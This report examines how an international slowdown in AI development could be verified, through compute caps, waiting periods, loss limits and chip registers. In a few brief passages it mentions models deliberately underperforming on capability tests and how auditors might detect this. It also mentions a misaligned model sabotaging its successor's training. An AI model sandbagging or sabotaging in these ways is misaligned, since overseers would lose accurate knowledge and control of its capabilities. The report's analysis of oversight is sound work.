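# Verifying an International Slowdown in AI Development by Monitoring Compute and Capabilities

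## What a slowdown would limit and what verification must show

A slowdown in AI development is a deliberate limit on how fast the capabilities of the most advanced AI systems grow, ranging from a mild limit to a full pause. A state that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, so rival states are likely to accept a limit only if each can see that the others are complying. Verification means gathering and judging the evidence of compliance. There are precedents in arms control, where states have counted missile silos from satellites and inspectors have measured uranium at enrichment plants. There is less to observe in AI development, because a model is a file of numbers and the chips used to train a new one can be used the next hour to answer customers' questions. As of December 2026, no international agreement limits AI development, and the methods for verifying one are proposals, prototypes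 and experiments.

### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability yet reached. It is a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions whose result depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers do this arithmetic on specialised chips. They put thousands of these chips in one data centre, connected by very fast links, because the chips must exchange results constantly during training.

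Training starts with pre-training, in which the network processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books and computer code, predicting each next token. After every batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the total is easy to estimate. A hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. An H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia, can do about 10¹⁵ of these a second at best. Running at 40 per cent of that speed, 20,000 H100s would take almost three months to train the model.

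Post-training turns this predictor of text into something useful. Developers show the model examples of good answers, then set it tasks such as repairing a program and adjust the weights to favour the attempts that succeed. The model's training compute is all the operations in these stages combined. To attempt the tasks, the model has to run repeatedly. Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference, and it also happens when a customer asks a chatbot a question. A good part of modern training therefore consists of inference, which makes training and inference hard to tell apart from outside.

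Compute, algorithms and data all drive AI progress. More compute allows a bigger network or a longer training run. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed amount of compute yields a stronger model each year. Data determines what a model can learn, and some of it now comes from other models. In distillation, a company trains its model on a stronger model's outputs, which can give it part of the stronger model's ability at a fraction of the original cost.

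These inputs also feed one another. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which take compute, and AI models now do part of the research. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Code is a loose measure of progress. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, provided a more direct one in November, when it found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). In full recursive self-improvement, the furthest stage of this process, models would build their own successors without people. A slowdown rule that limits only one input still leaves the others free to grow.

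### What a rule could limit

People who want a slowdown disagree about what to slow. The usual word in 2026 is "pacing", but Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what it means in practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), uses it to mean giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and having outside evaluators confirm that they have done so, rather than halting development. A treaty would need a more definite statement of what must slow down.

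| Rule | What the verifier has to establish | What the rule leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | How many operations went into each model | Better algorithms and data |
| Cap on chips or data-centre power | How many chips a state has, or how much electricity they draw | What the owner does with the chips |
| Fixed shares of compute for customers and safety work | What each group of chips is doing | The remaining share |
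| Waiting period before a new model helps build the next | When the model was finished and what it has done since | Research by people and older models |
| Ban on some research | What researchers and their AI systems are working on | Anything outside the ban's definition |
| Full pause | That nobody is improving a frontier model anywhere | Use of existing models |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) combines two of these. It proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict both the scale of training and dangerous research, while letting people keep using current, safe AI applications. A cap on hardware is cruder, but a post on the blog Continuations argues that even a coarse limit on new computing capacity would cause a significant delay, because recursive self-improvement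 depends on adding massive amounts of it. Such a cap is also easier to verify, because buildings and chips are easier to count than ideas. But a state that already owns many chips could keep training with them.

Rules on how companies divide their compute aim to limit research without limiting business. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American law from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would have companies spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on inference for outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research, leaving 5 per cent for improving capabilities. Most research mixes safety with capabilities, so an auditor would struggle to settle what belongs in the 25 per cent. The proposals would therefore make companies publish the code and results of that work, with limited exceptions, so that a company using it for capabilities research would be paying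 for advances that every competitor could use. A company could also get around the customer share if an outside firm bought inference, used it to produce training data and sold the data back. Companies would therefore also have to agree not to buy such data or train on customers' records.

The waiting period is the rule gaining the most support. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes it one of five principles for American legislation and suggests starting with 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project proposes a much stricter version, in which only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier could assist AI research. With a wait that long, the public would probably get each model before the company's own researchers could use it for AI research, and a misaligned model would have to wait longer for a chance to sabotage its successor's training.

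Anthropic itself has adopted a wait of only 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates how much time that could gain. If six more generations of models separate us from the point where the company can no longer stop its AI, and nothing advances during each wait, the gain is 6 × 14 = 84 days. The same calculation gives a total gain of 12 to 18 months for Amodei's proposed legal wait. Both figures are upper bounds because people and older models would keep working during the waits.

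A full pause is the simplest rule to state. The AI Futures Project would enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their compute on outside customers, and treats it as a stopgap that needs little preparation. A pause would still allow a little progress, because companies could stockpile training data beforehand and people would keep making inference cheaper. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants a pause on AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal.

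Some proposals tie the speed of AI development to safety instead of to a fixed quantity. Amodei's fifth principle would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security. The AI Futures Project goes further, imagining a ceiling on risk itself, such as a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month for each company, as estimated by several independent assessors. A risk ceiling is closer to what people care about, but it would be a poor basis for a treaty between rivals, at least at first. Two honest assessors could disagree tenfold about the same company, and neither government could show that the other's figure was wrong.

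Amodei's September essay also ranks the agreements that the United States might reach with its adversaries by feasibility, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) recounts. The most feasible would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. It would be harder to agree on testing models before release for dangers such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. Amodei compares this limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers and left each side its deterrent. He argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage.

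The measures are ranked by how readily governments might sign them, which does not quite match how easily governments could verify them. The ban they would sign most readily serves everyone's interest, but a secret weapons programme that uses AI is about as hard to find as one that does not, and the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has never had an inspection system. Tests before release are fairly easy to witness, but they miss any model that a company keeps for its own use. The speed limit is the hardest to verify because it concerns work inside the company.

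### Turning an aim into a claim that someone can check

Nobody can check whether a country is "slowing recursive self-improvement". Anthropic's promise is more exact. In the wording Häggström quotes, for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at improving future models' capabilities. If the United States and China wrote the same promise into a treaty, with 60 days instead of 14, an inspector would still find almost every phrase open to dispute.

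Defining *a model that advances the frontier* requires a measure of capability and a threshold. The AI Futures Project suggests using something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and adding some private tests that companies cannot prepare for. The treaty could then cover any model that scores a set number of points above the best model on a shared register. This rule would give companies a reason to make their models underperform on the tests. The group thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks, which tends to reveal hidden ability, and by having AI auditors search the company's work for signs that it trained the model to underperform.

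A waiting period that begins after a model is trained has no clear start date, because training has no natural end. Developers save copies of the weights along the way, and many keep adjusting a model after its release. A company could announce that it had finished training, then make its main improvements during the waiting period. The treaty would have to count from the last change to the weights and cover the saved copies too.

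The phrase *research aimed at improving capabilities* is also hard to apply. Safety and security work may still use the new model during Anthropic's 14 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, so someone has to separate that work from capabilities research. If an engineer asks the model to find faults in the software that runs the company's training jobs, the work could count as either. The AI Futures Project expects auditors to manage the sorting with some practice, but would drop the exceptions if they made the rule too complex or too easy to game. The words *that model* leave another gap, since a company could distil the new model into a smaller one and use that instead.

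With these repairs, the party promises roughly that for 60 days after the last change to the weights of model M, no chip under its control will run M, an earlier saved copy of M or any model trained on M's outputs for a job in the listed categories of research. These terms refer to things that leave traces, so a verifier could ask for a dated digital fingerprint of the weights, a list of chips and a record of the jobs they ran. Compliance would still be difficult to prove, because a single violation on any chip breaks the promise and no number of clean records can rule one out.

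### Detection, delay and false alarms

A verifier cannot prove that nothing happened, so the useful measure is its detection probability, the chance that it notices a given violation within a stated time. As an invented example, suppose a party reports 10,000 computing jobs during the 60 days and 100 of them, or 1 per cent, break the rule. If inspectors examine *n* jobs at random and recognise every violation they see, their chance of finding at least one is about 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is 39 per cent for 50 jobs, 87 per cent for 200 and 95 per cent for 300. Inspectors can therefore have a good chance of catching violations without examining every job, provided they are not very rare.

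Real inspectors also flag some compliant cases by mistake. The share of compliant cases that a test wrongly flags is its false alarm rate. If that rate is 1 per cent and 1 per cent of jobs are violations, a sample of 200 jobs will contain on average two real violations and produce about two false alarms, so about half of the accusations will be wrong. Even a rate this low can therefore wreck an agreement between governments that already distrust each other, and real cheats could dismiss accusations as false alarms. Any workable scheme needs a second, more careful check between the first flag and the accusation.

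The speed of detection matters as much. If inspectors discover on day 90 that a company broke a 60-day wait, they can punish it, but the company already has what it wanted. A slower violation, such as a training run of several months, gives them more chances to detect it. A verifier with a 20 per cent chance of noticing a secret project each month would have a 74 per cent chance of noticing it within six months and a 93 per cent chance within a year, if each month's chance were independent of the others. The chances are seldom independent, because a site hidden well enough to escape notice one month will probably escape it the next.

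Verification must detect cheating before the cheater can gain a lead that others cannot undo. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, applies the same reasoning. It aims to detect the diversion of fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, because a state could quickly turn either into a weapon. For AI, the margin is uncertain but not long. Amodei estimates, as Parekh reports, that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If verification took a year to detect cheating, the cheater might already have taken the lead.

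This arithmetic assumes that the forbidden jobs are on the list. If the inspected party runs them on chips it never reported, sampling cannot find them, however large the sample. Checking declared activity tests whether a party's reports are true, and the party can help by opening its records or letting inspectors attach equipment. Finding undeclared activity tests whether the reports are complete, and the verifier has to do this without the party's help, using satellites, trade records, intelligence and informants. In Iraq, for example, the IAEA visited the declared sites through the 1980s while the government pursued a secret enrichment programme that came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. Better checks on declared sites give a cheating party more reason to work elsewhere. An accurate count of chips is valuable partly because it limits how much computing a party could do with unreported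 chips.

### Where the politics stood in December 2026

Companies and governments did not establish a verified international limit in the second half of 2026. In July, more than 1,300 employees from every American frontier company signed an open letter, quoted by Fist and Khan, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The signatories were asking only for the ability to slow down, a request modest enough that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported it. IFP, an American think tank, later recommended that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

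The heads of the companies went further in September. Amodei published the first essay on the 12th. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that Elon Musk of xAI replied "Dario is right" and that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was considering slower development. Within days, Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, reported that China's foreign ministry had dismissed the calls as fearmongering and that President Trump had shown no interest. Singer thought Beijing's position might well change once Chinese companies saw evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models, and said the science of verification was still in its early stages.

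Later that month Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue about "super intelligence", the term both leaders now prefer, and on a channel for reporting incidents. The White House did not say what would count as an incident, but it said the next exchange would take place by November (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the dialogue must not drift towards global governance. The governments could one day use such a channel to ask whether a rule had been broken, but no such rule exists yet.

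On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that calls for outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but it does not bind any Chinese company. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalised self-regulation.

On 30 November, Anthropic followed with its 14-day wait and delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei said no specific incident prompted the delay. The wait is the closest thing yet to a speed limit on AI research, but it applies to only one company, which chose the length itself and calls the measure an experiment.

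## Training compute as the quantity to limit

Most proposals for slowing AI start with training compute because it is the easiest input to count. Training uses thousands of expensive chips, which is why Scher and colleagues think a limit is practical to verify. Compute is also related to capability. When developers train bigger networks on more text with the same methods, the networks' errors in predicting text fall along a smooth curve, known as a scaling law, although each further gain of the same size takes far more compute than the last. A limit on compute therefore roughly limits capability as long as methods stay the same. Most of the arguments against using compute as a proxy for capability are based on the fact that methods keep improving.

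### From parameters and tokens to chips

The standard approximation for pre-training is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. To process one token, the network does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations each, which makes six. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the sum is

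6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Some networks, called mixtures of experts, use only part of their parameters for each token, and N then stands for the part in use.

A verifier can calculate the same total from the hardware. An H100 has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, it does 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days, which is 29 days on 1,000 chips or three days on 10,000. The 70-billion-parameter model would take six months on 1,000 chips.

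Each of these two calculations is a check on the other. If a company declared that model but had run 10,000 H100s for 60 days, its chips could have done about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and it would have to explain how it used the remaining compute, which is more than two thirds of the total. A treaty would also have to define what counts as an operation, since an H100 does about twice as many per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

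### The thresholds in the draft agreement

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would need approval from the coalition's authorities, who would monitor the training. Smaller runs would require neither approval nor monitoring.

The upper threshold is below the compute used to train some models already released. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using both, but nobody could lawfully repeat the training. Scher and colleagues argue that a low threshold is justified because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and a limit set too high could do enormous harm. They also expect better algorithms and data to make models trained at the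 threshold more capable, potentially much more, by the time an agreement takes effect.

The lower threshold suits a separate rule in the draft, under which nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in 18 days but would take five years to reach 10²⁴.

A government could instead cap the total power of its data centres, which would avoid disputes over what counts as training. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers, networking and cooling, so one gigawatt runs about 700,000 of them. At 40 per cent utilisation, they could do 10²⁴ FLOP every hour. A power cap high enough for a country's ordinary AI business would therefore leave room for thousands of forbidden training runs a year, unless someone also checked what the chips were doing. The same cap would also allow more computation as hardware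 improved. Nvidia's B200, the successor to the H100, does about 1.6 times as many operations per watt. A power cap has the advantage of covering everything, including experiments, post-training and inference, so it works better as a limit on a state's total AI effort than on any one model.

### How fast better algorithms erode a cap

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much less compute it takes to reach the same result as methods improve. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models had cut it by a factor of 3.7.

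If the two gains multiply, the total over six years is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Suppose two governments agree today to cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, and this rate continues. After three years, a run at the cap would achieve what nearly 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP (1.9³ times the cap) achieves now. That is slightly more than the 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of the 70-billion-parameter model, which the cap forbids today. After about six and a half years, a run at the cap would match a run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, which is sixty times the limit.

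The true rate at the frontier is probably higher. Many improvements help large training runs more than small ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, and Patel and Han's runs were 100,000 times smaller than the cap. If the gain were threefold a year, the sixtyfold gap would close in less than four years.

Progress can also come in one jump. In September 2026 the AI company Magic reported, in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, that it had matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading downloadable model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. Magic's run used about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, around half of what OpenAI used to pre-train GPT-3 in 2020, and 1,000 H100s could do it in under five days. Under the draft agreement, the run would have needed approval but would have been well below the threshold for the ban. A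 cap based on published models could therefore be out of date on the day the parties sign it, although other companies would not necessarily gain fiftyfold, since the leading laboratories keep their recipes secret and may already have many of the same improvements.

It is less clear whether algorithmic progress is speeding up. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) examined seven public records of algorithmic efficiency, on problems from image recognition to chess. It found no clear change of slope in any of them, including the two to which language models had contributed. However, public records don't include advances that companies keep private. In November, OpenAI released some of its own records.

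### OpenAI's record of pre-training loss

Pre-training loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published loss figures even though they help competitors, because he wants companies to build shared safety standards on them. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for the model at 0.76.

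METR analysed 13 models, all of which OpenAI had tested on the same held-out sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

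The size of the break depends on how one draws the trend lines. METR now gives a range of four to ten times, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less distinct, partly because its curve had not flattened first, as OpenAI's had. Two indices of general capability show no matching break.

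A more mundane explanation comes from gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, who argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pre-training. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary research at once, on chips it had accumulated in the meantime. This fits the data well, since loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. If gw is right, part of the steep fall is a single delayed step, and projecting it forward would be a mistake.

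The effect a compute cap would have had depends on how much of the fall in loss came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. A cap would have stopped the larger runs, but it would have affected better methods only by reducing the compute available for testing them. Loss figures alone cannot separate the two contributions, so a verifier would also need to know each model's training compute.

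Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only when their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a set milestone. One clear advantage of limiting loss rather than compute is that a better pre-training recipe does not loosen the limit. But measuring loss requires running the model on a test that its developer has not seen, whereas counting chips requires no access to the model.

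Loss is also easier to manipulate. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this, but might struggle to tell whether an unusual way of splitting text into tokens was a trick or a design choice. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal because they expect auditors to notice gross manipulation and the parties to amend the standard as they learn.

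### What a pre-training count leaves out

A limit on pre-training, whether measured in FLOP or loss, does not cover what developers do to the model afterwards. Reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training in which the model practises tasks, can raise capability a great deal while loss stays the same. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, gives examples. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese site oaoage, reproduces some of them, scored on an index of general capability.

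| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Both scored higher than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-4.5 had much better pre-training than o1, o3 or GPT-4o. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning.

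Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. He took 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and measured the loss of the base model behind each. Among models with equal loss, newer ones gained 6.9 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 13.3 a year for the best downloadable models overall. This suggests that freezing loss would remove only about half of the progress, with a margin of error from a quarter to about two thirds. The estimate may not apply to the leading companies' models, and under a cap every developer would put more effort into improvements that the cap didn't limit. According to oaoage, Kaplan's objection includes this shift, because more reinforcement learning could be the more dangerous way to make progress.

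A compute rule needs to count post-training too, and the draft agreement does so by applying its limits to total training FLOP. The count must include the compute used to generate the model's attempts at tasks as well as the compute used to update its weights. For a model with 70 billion parameters, generating an attempt of 20,000 tokens and then training on it takes about eight operations per parameter per token, or 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A budget of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow about 90 million such attempts, so a developer who started from an existing model could do extensive post-training within the limit.

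Distillation raises a similar accounting problem. Suppose a model with 500 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens of training text for a model with 10 billion. Training the small model on that text takes 6 × 10²² FLOP. Writing the text takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly seventeen times as much. A rule that counts only the small model's own training therefore leaves out most of the compute used to produce it. Counting the writing as well would require someone to establish which of the large model's outputs became training data, even though they looked like answers to customers when they were generated.

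A count of training compute excludes inference at the time of use, because that inference leaves the weights unchanged. But a model often does better on a hard problem if it can reason for longer or try several times. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up in three of four measures of capability at about the time that developers began to use more inference and heavier reinforcement learning. The fourth measure, which showed no speed-up, allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Techkoll reports that METR's researchers suggest models also differ in how well they use extra output, which could explain why OpenAI's loss and the capability indices have moved differently. A cap on training compute could not stop the owner of an existing model from using more chips to get better answers, though a cap on chips or power would at least limit total compute.

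### Lowering the cap or limiting research

To counter the erosion, Scher and colleagues would let the parties change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect. The table shows how far the parties would have to lower a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP after three years to cancel the gains in efficiency, and how soon 16 H100s, the most that anyone could keep unmonitored, would reach the new cap. The tenfold rate is a hypothetical one for research that AI has greatly accelerated.

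| Efficiency gain per year | Cap after three years | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 9 months |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 10 weeks |
| 10-fold | 10²¹ FLOP | 2 days |

If efficiency grows at the slowest rate, lowering the cap works for several years. At the faster rates, the cap soon falls so low that clusters too small to monitor could exceed it, and the parties would have to tighten the rule on chips as well. They would also need to agree on how fast efficiency was growing, but the companies that know best have commercial reasons to keep that secret.

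The alternative is to slow the improvement itself. The draft agreement restricts research on frontier AI for this reason, and Larsen and colleagues would favour Pachocki's limit much more if it came with such measures. They worry about an overhang, meaning progress that companies have discovered but are not allowed to use. A spy could steal it, and a party that left the agreement could apply all of it at once. After three years at the 1.9-fold rate, a state that broke a compute cap with a run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP could train a model that would need 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. Larsen and colleagues also argue that nearly every way of slowing AI creates some overhang, and that an overhang does net harm only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained.

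Research limits would have to cover work on training data as well as algorithms. In Patel and Han's experiments, better training text accounted for more of the gain than better models did, and collecting and filtering text is hard to distinguish from ordinary software work. A compute cap makes research somewhat easier to limit. If many improvements help only in large runs, as Davidson says, researchers who cannot lawfully make such runs will find it harder to discover which ideas work at scale.

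## Counting AI chips from factory to data centre

A limit on training compute is enforceable only if the verifier knows roughly how many AI chips exist and who holds them. MIRI's *Summary* recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, because many data centres never train AI and only a few companies can make the chips.

### From the lithography machine to the shredder

To make a chip, a lithography machine first uses light to print a pattern on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines used for the most advanced chips. Most of those machines are in the factories of the Taiwanese company TSMC, which made over 90 per cent of the world's advanced semiconductors in 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A packaging plant then joins each processor to several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is fast enough to keep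 the processor supplied with data. Other companies build the packaged chips into servers, which reach a data centre through one or more sellers.

| Step | Who could report it | How a verifier could check |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML and the chip factories | Compare export records with the machines on the factory floor |
| Fabrication | TSMC and other chip factories | Compare wafers started with purchases of blank wafers and chemicals |
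| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Divide the stacks sold by the number in each chip |
| Packaging | TSMC and its contractors | Count finished chips at the exit and record their serial numbers |
| Server assembly | Server makers | Match serial numbers received with serial numbers shipped |
| Sale | Sellers, buyers and customs offices | Compare the records of both sides and both countries |
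| Installation | Data-centre owners | Visit and read a random sample of serial numbers |
| Retirement | Owners and recyclers | Watch the chips being shredded |

The packaging plant is the best place to start counting chips. Before packaging, nobody knows exactly how many chips will work. A wafer holds about 60 processors the size of an H100, but some are faulty, and factories keep the working share secret. After packaging, each chip is a finished product that can be identified individually, and the chips have not yet been shipped to many different countries.

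Memory purchases provide a second count of AI chips, one that the packaging plant does not control. Each Nvidia B200 uses eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If a company bought 8 million stacks and declared 900,000 B200s, it would have to show that it still had the other 800,000 stacks, which are enough for another 100,000 chips. Lithography machines allow only a looser check, because their capacity limits total chip production but doesn't show how much of it went into AI chips.

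An owner could build a secret stock by reporting working chips as scrap. These reports would be plausible because chips do break. If 2 per cent of a stock of 40 million failed each year, owners would write off 800,000 chips annually, and the verifier could not rely on their reports alone. A chip should leave the register only after an inspector has seen it destroyed.

### The accounting equation

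The register leads to a simple sum:

chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips declared − chips proved destroyed

Nuclear inspectors do the same with uranium and plutonium, and call the remainder "material unaccounted for". Chips are easier to account for in one respect, because they are separate objects with serial numbers. Plutonium sticks to the inside of pipes, so a plant's books never balance exactly.

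No such register exists for AI chips, and published figures come from company accounts and analysts' estimates. Epoch AI estimated that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of them were running. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports an Epoch estimate that the 60 or so largest AI data centres held about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or 27 per cent of the world's AI compute. The implied world total of about 44 million is rough because some of those sites were still under construction.

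Extrapolating from sales growth gives a different figure. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at the same rate, the 20 million would have become about 32 million by mid-2026. The two figures differ by 12 million, so public estimates are far too rough to enforce a treaty.

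An error of one per cent in a count of 44 million H100-equivalents could leave 440,000 missing. At the 40 per cent utilisation assumed earlier, that many could reach the draft agreement's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about an hour and a half and complete a frontier run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in four days. Even 100,000 could reach the cap in about seven hours. The owner would still have to bring the chips together, power them and cool them, which creates other chances of detection.

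Suppose that factories report making 44 million chips, owners declare 43.2 million and inspectors have seen 500,000 destroyed. That leaves 300,000 unaccounted for. If the production figure could be 1 per cent too high or too low, the true number missing is anywhere from zero to 740,000. The count is useful only if the chips are tracked by serial number. Inspectors can then identify each missing chip and its last known holder, who has to produce it or name the buyer.

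A register also needs to list chips in transit, not only installed ones. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts most chips as sold when the maker delivers them to its immediate customer, often a server assembler, and they may not be running in a data centre until months later. At the end of 2025, 4 million H100-equivalents had been sold but were not yet operating, a fifth of the total.

It also helps to count each chip model separately and convert to H100-equivalents at the end. Epoch AI converts by dividing a chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers by the H100's, so one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. According to Yam News (2026), a Taiwanese news site, Epoch found that China had about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 per cent of the computing power, because many of its chips are weaker models. The United States had acquired 72 per cent of the computing power added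 since 2022, and 78 per cent of that added in the first half of 2026.

### Registering chips sold before an agreement

New chips can be registered as they leave the packaging plant. Those already sold are scattered and would have to be added later under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. The agreement allows up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Two ordinary servers with eight H100s each just reach that limit, and a single server with eight B200s exceeds it. Universities, hospitals and small companies, as well as large ones, would therefore have to declare their equipment and perhaps move it.

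The largest owners' chips would be easy to count, because five companies' asset lists would cover most of the stock. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share has stayed the same, everyone else holds about 13 million H100-equivalents. The register would also have to record who uses each chip, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs.

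Scher and colleagues would have intelligence agencies and police forces in the member countries work together to find the rest. They would combine mandatory reporting with supply-chain records, power consumption data, publicly available information and whistleblowers. They could also demand a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site that the owner has not declared. Supply-chain records are the natural place to start, because Nvidia knows which assemblers it supplied, the assemblers know their customers, and each holder can show either the chip or a receipt for its sale.

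Fast growth makes chips easier to trace because most of the records are recent. In a stock that grows 2.5-fold a year, about 60 per cent of the computing power is less than a year old. But each nine-month delay in setting up a register roughly doubles the number of chips to trace.

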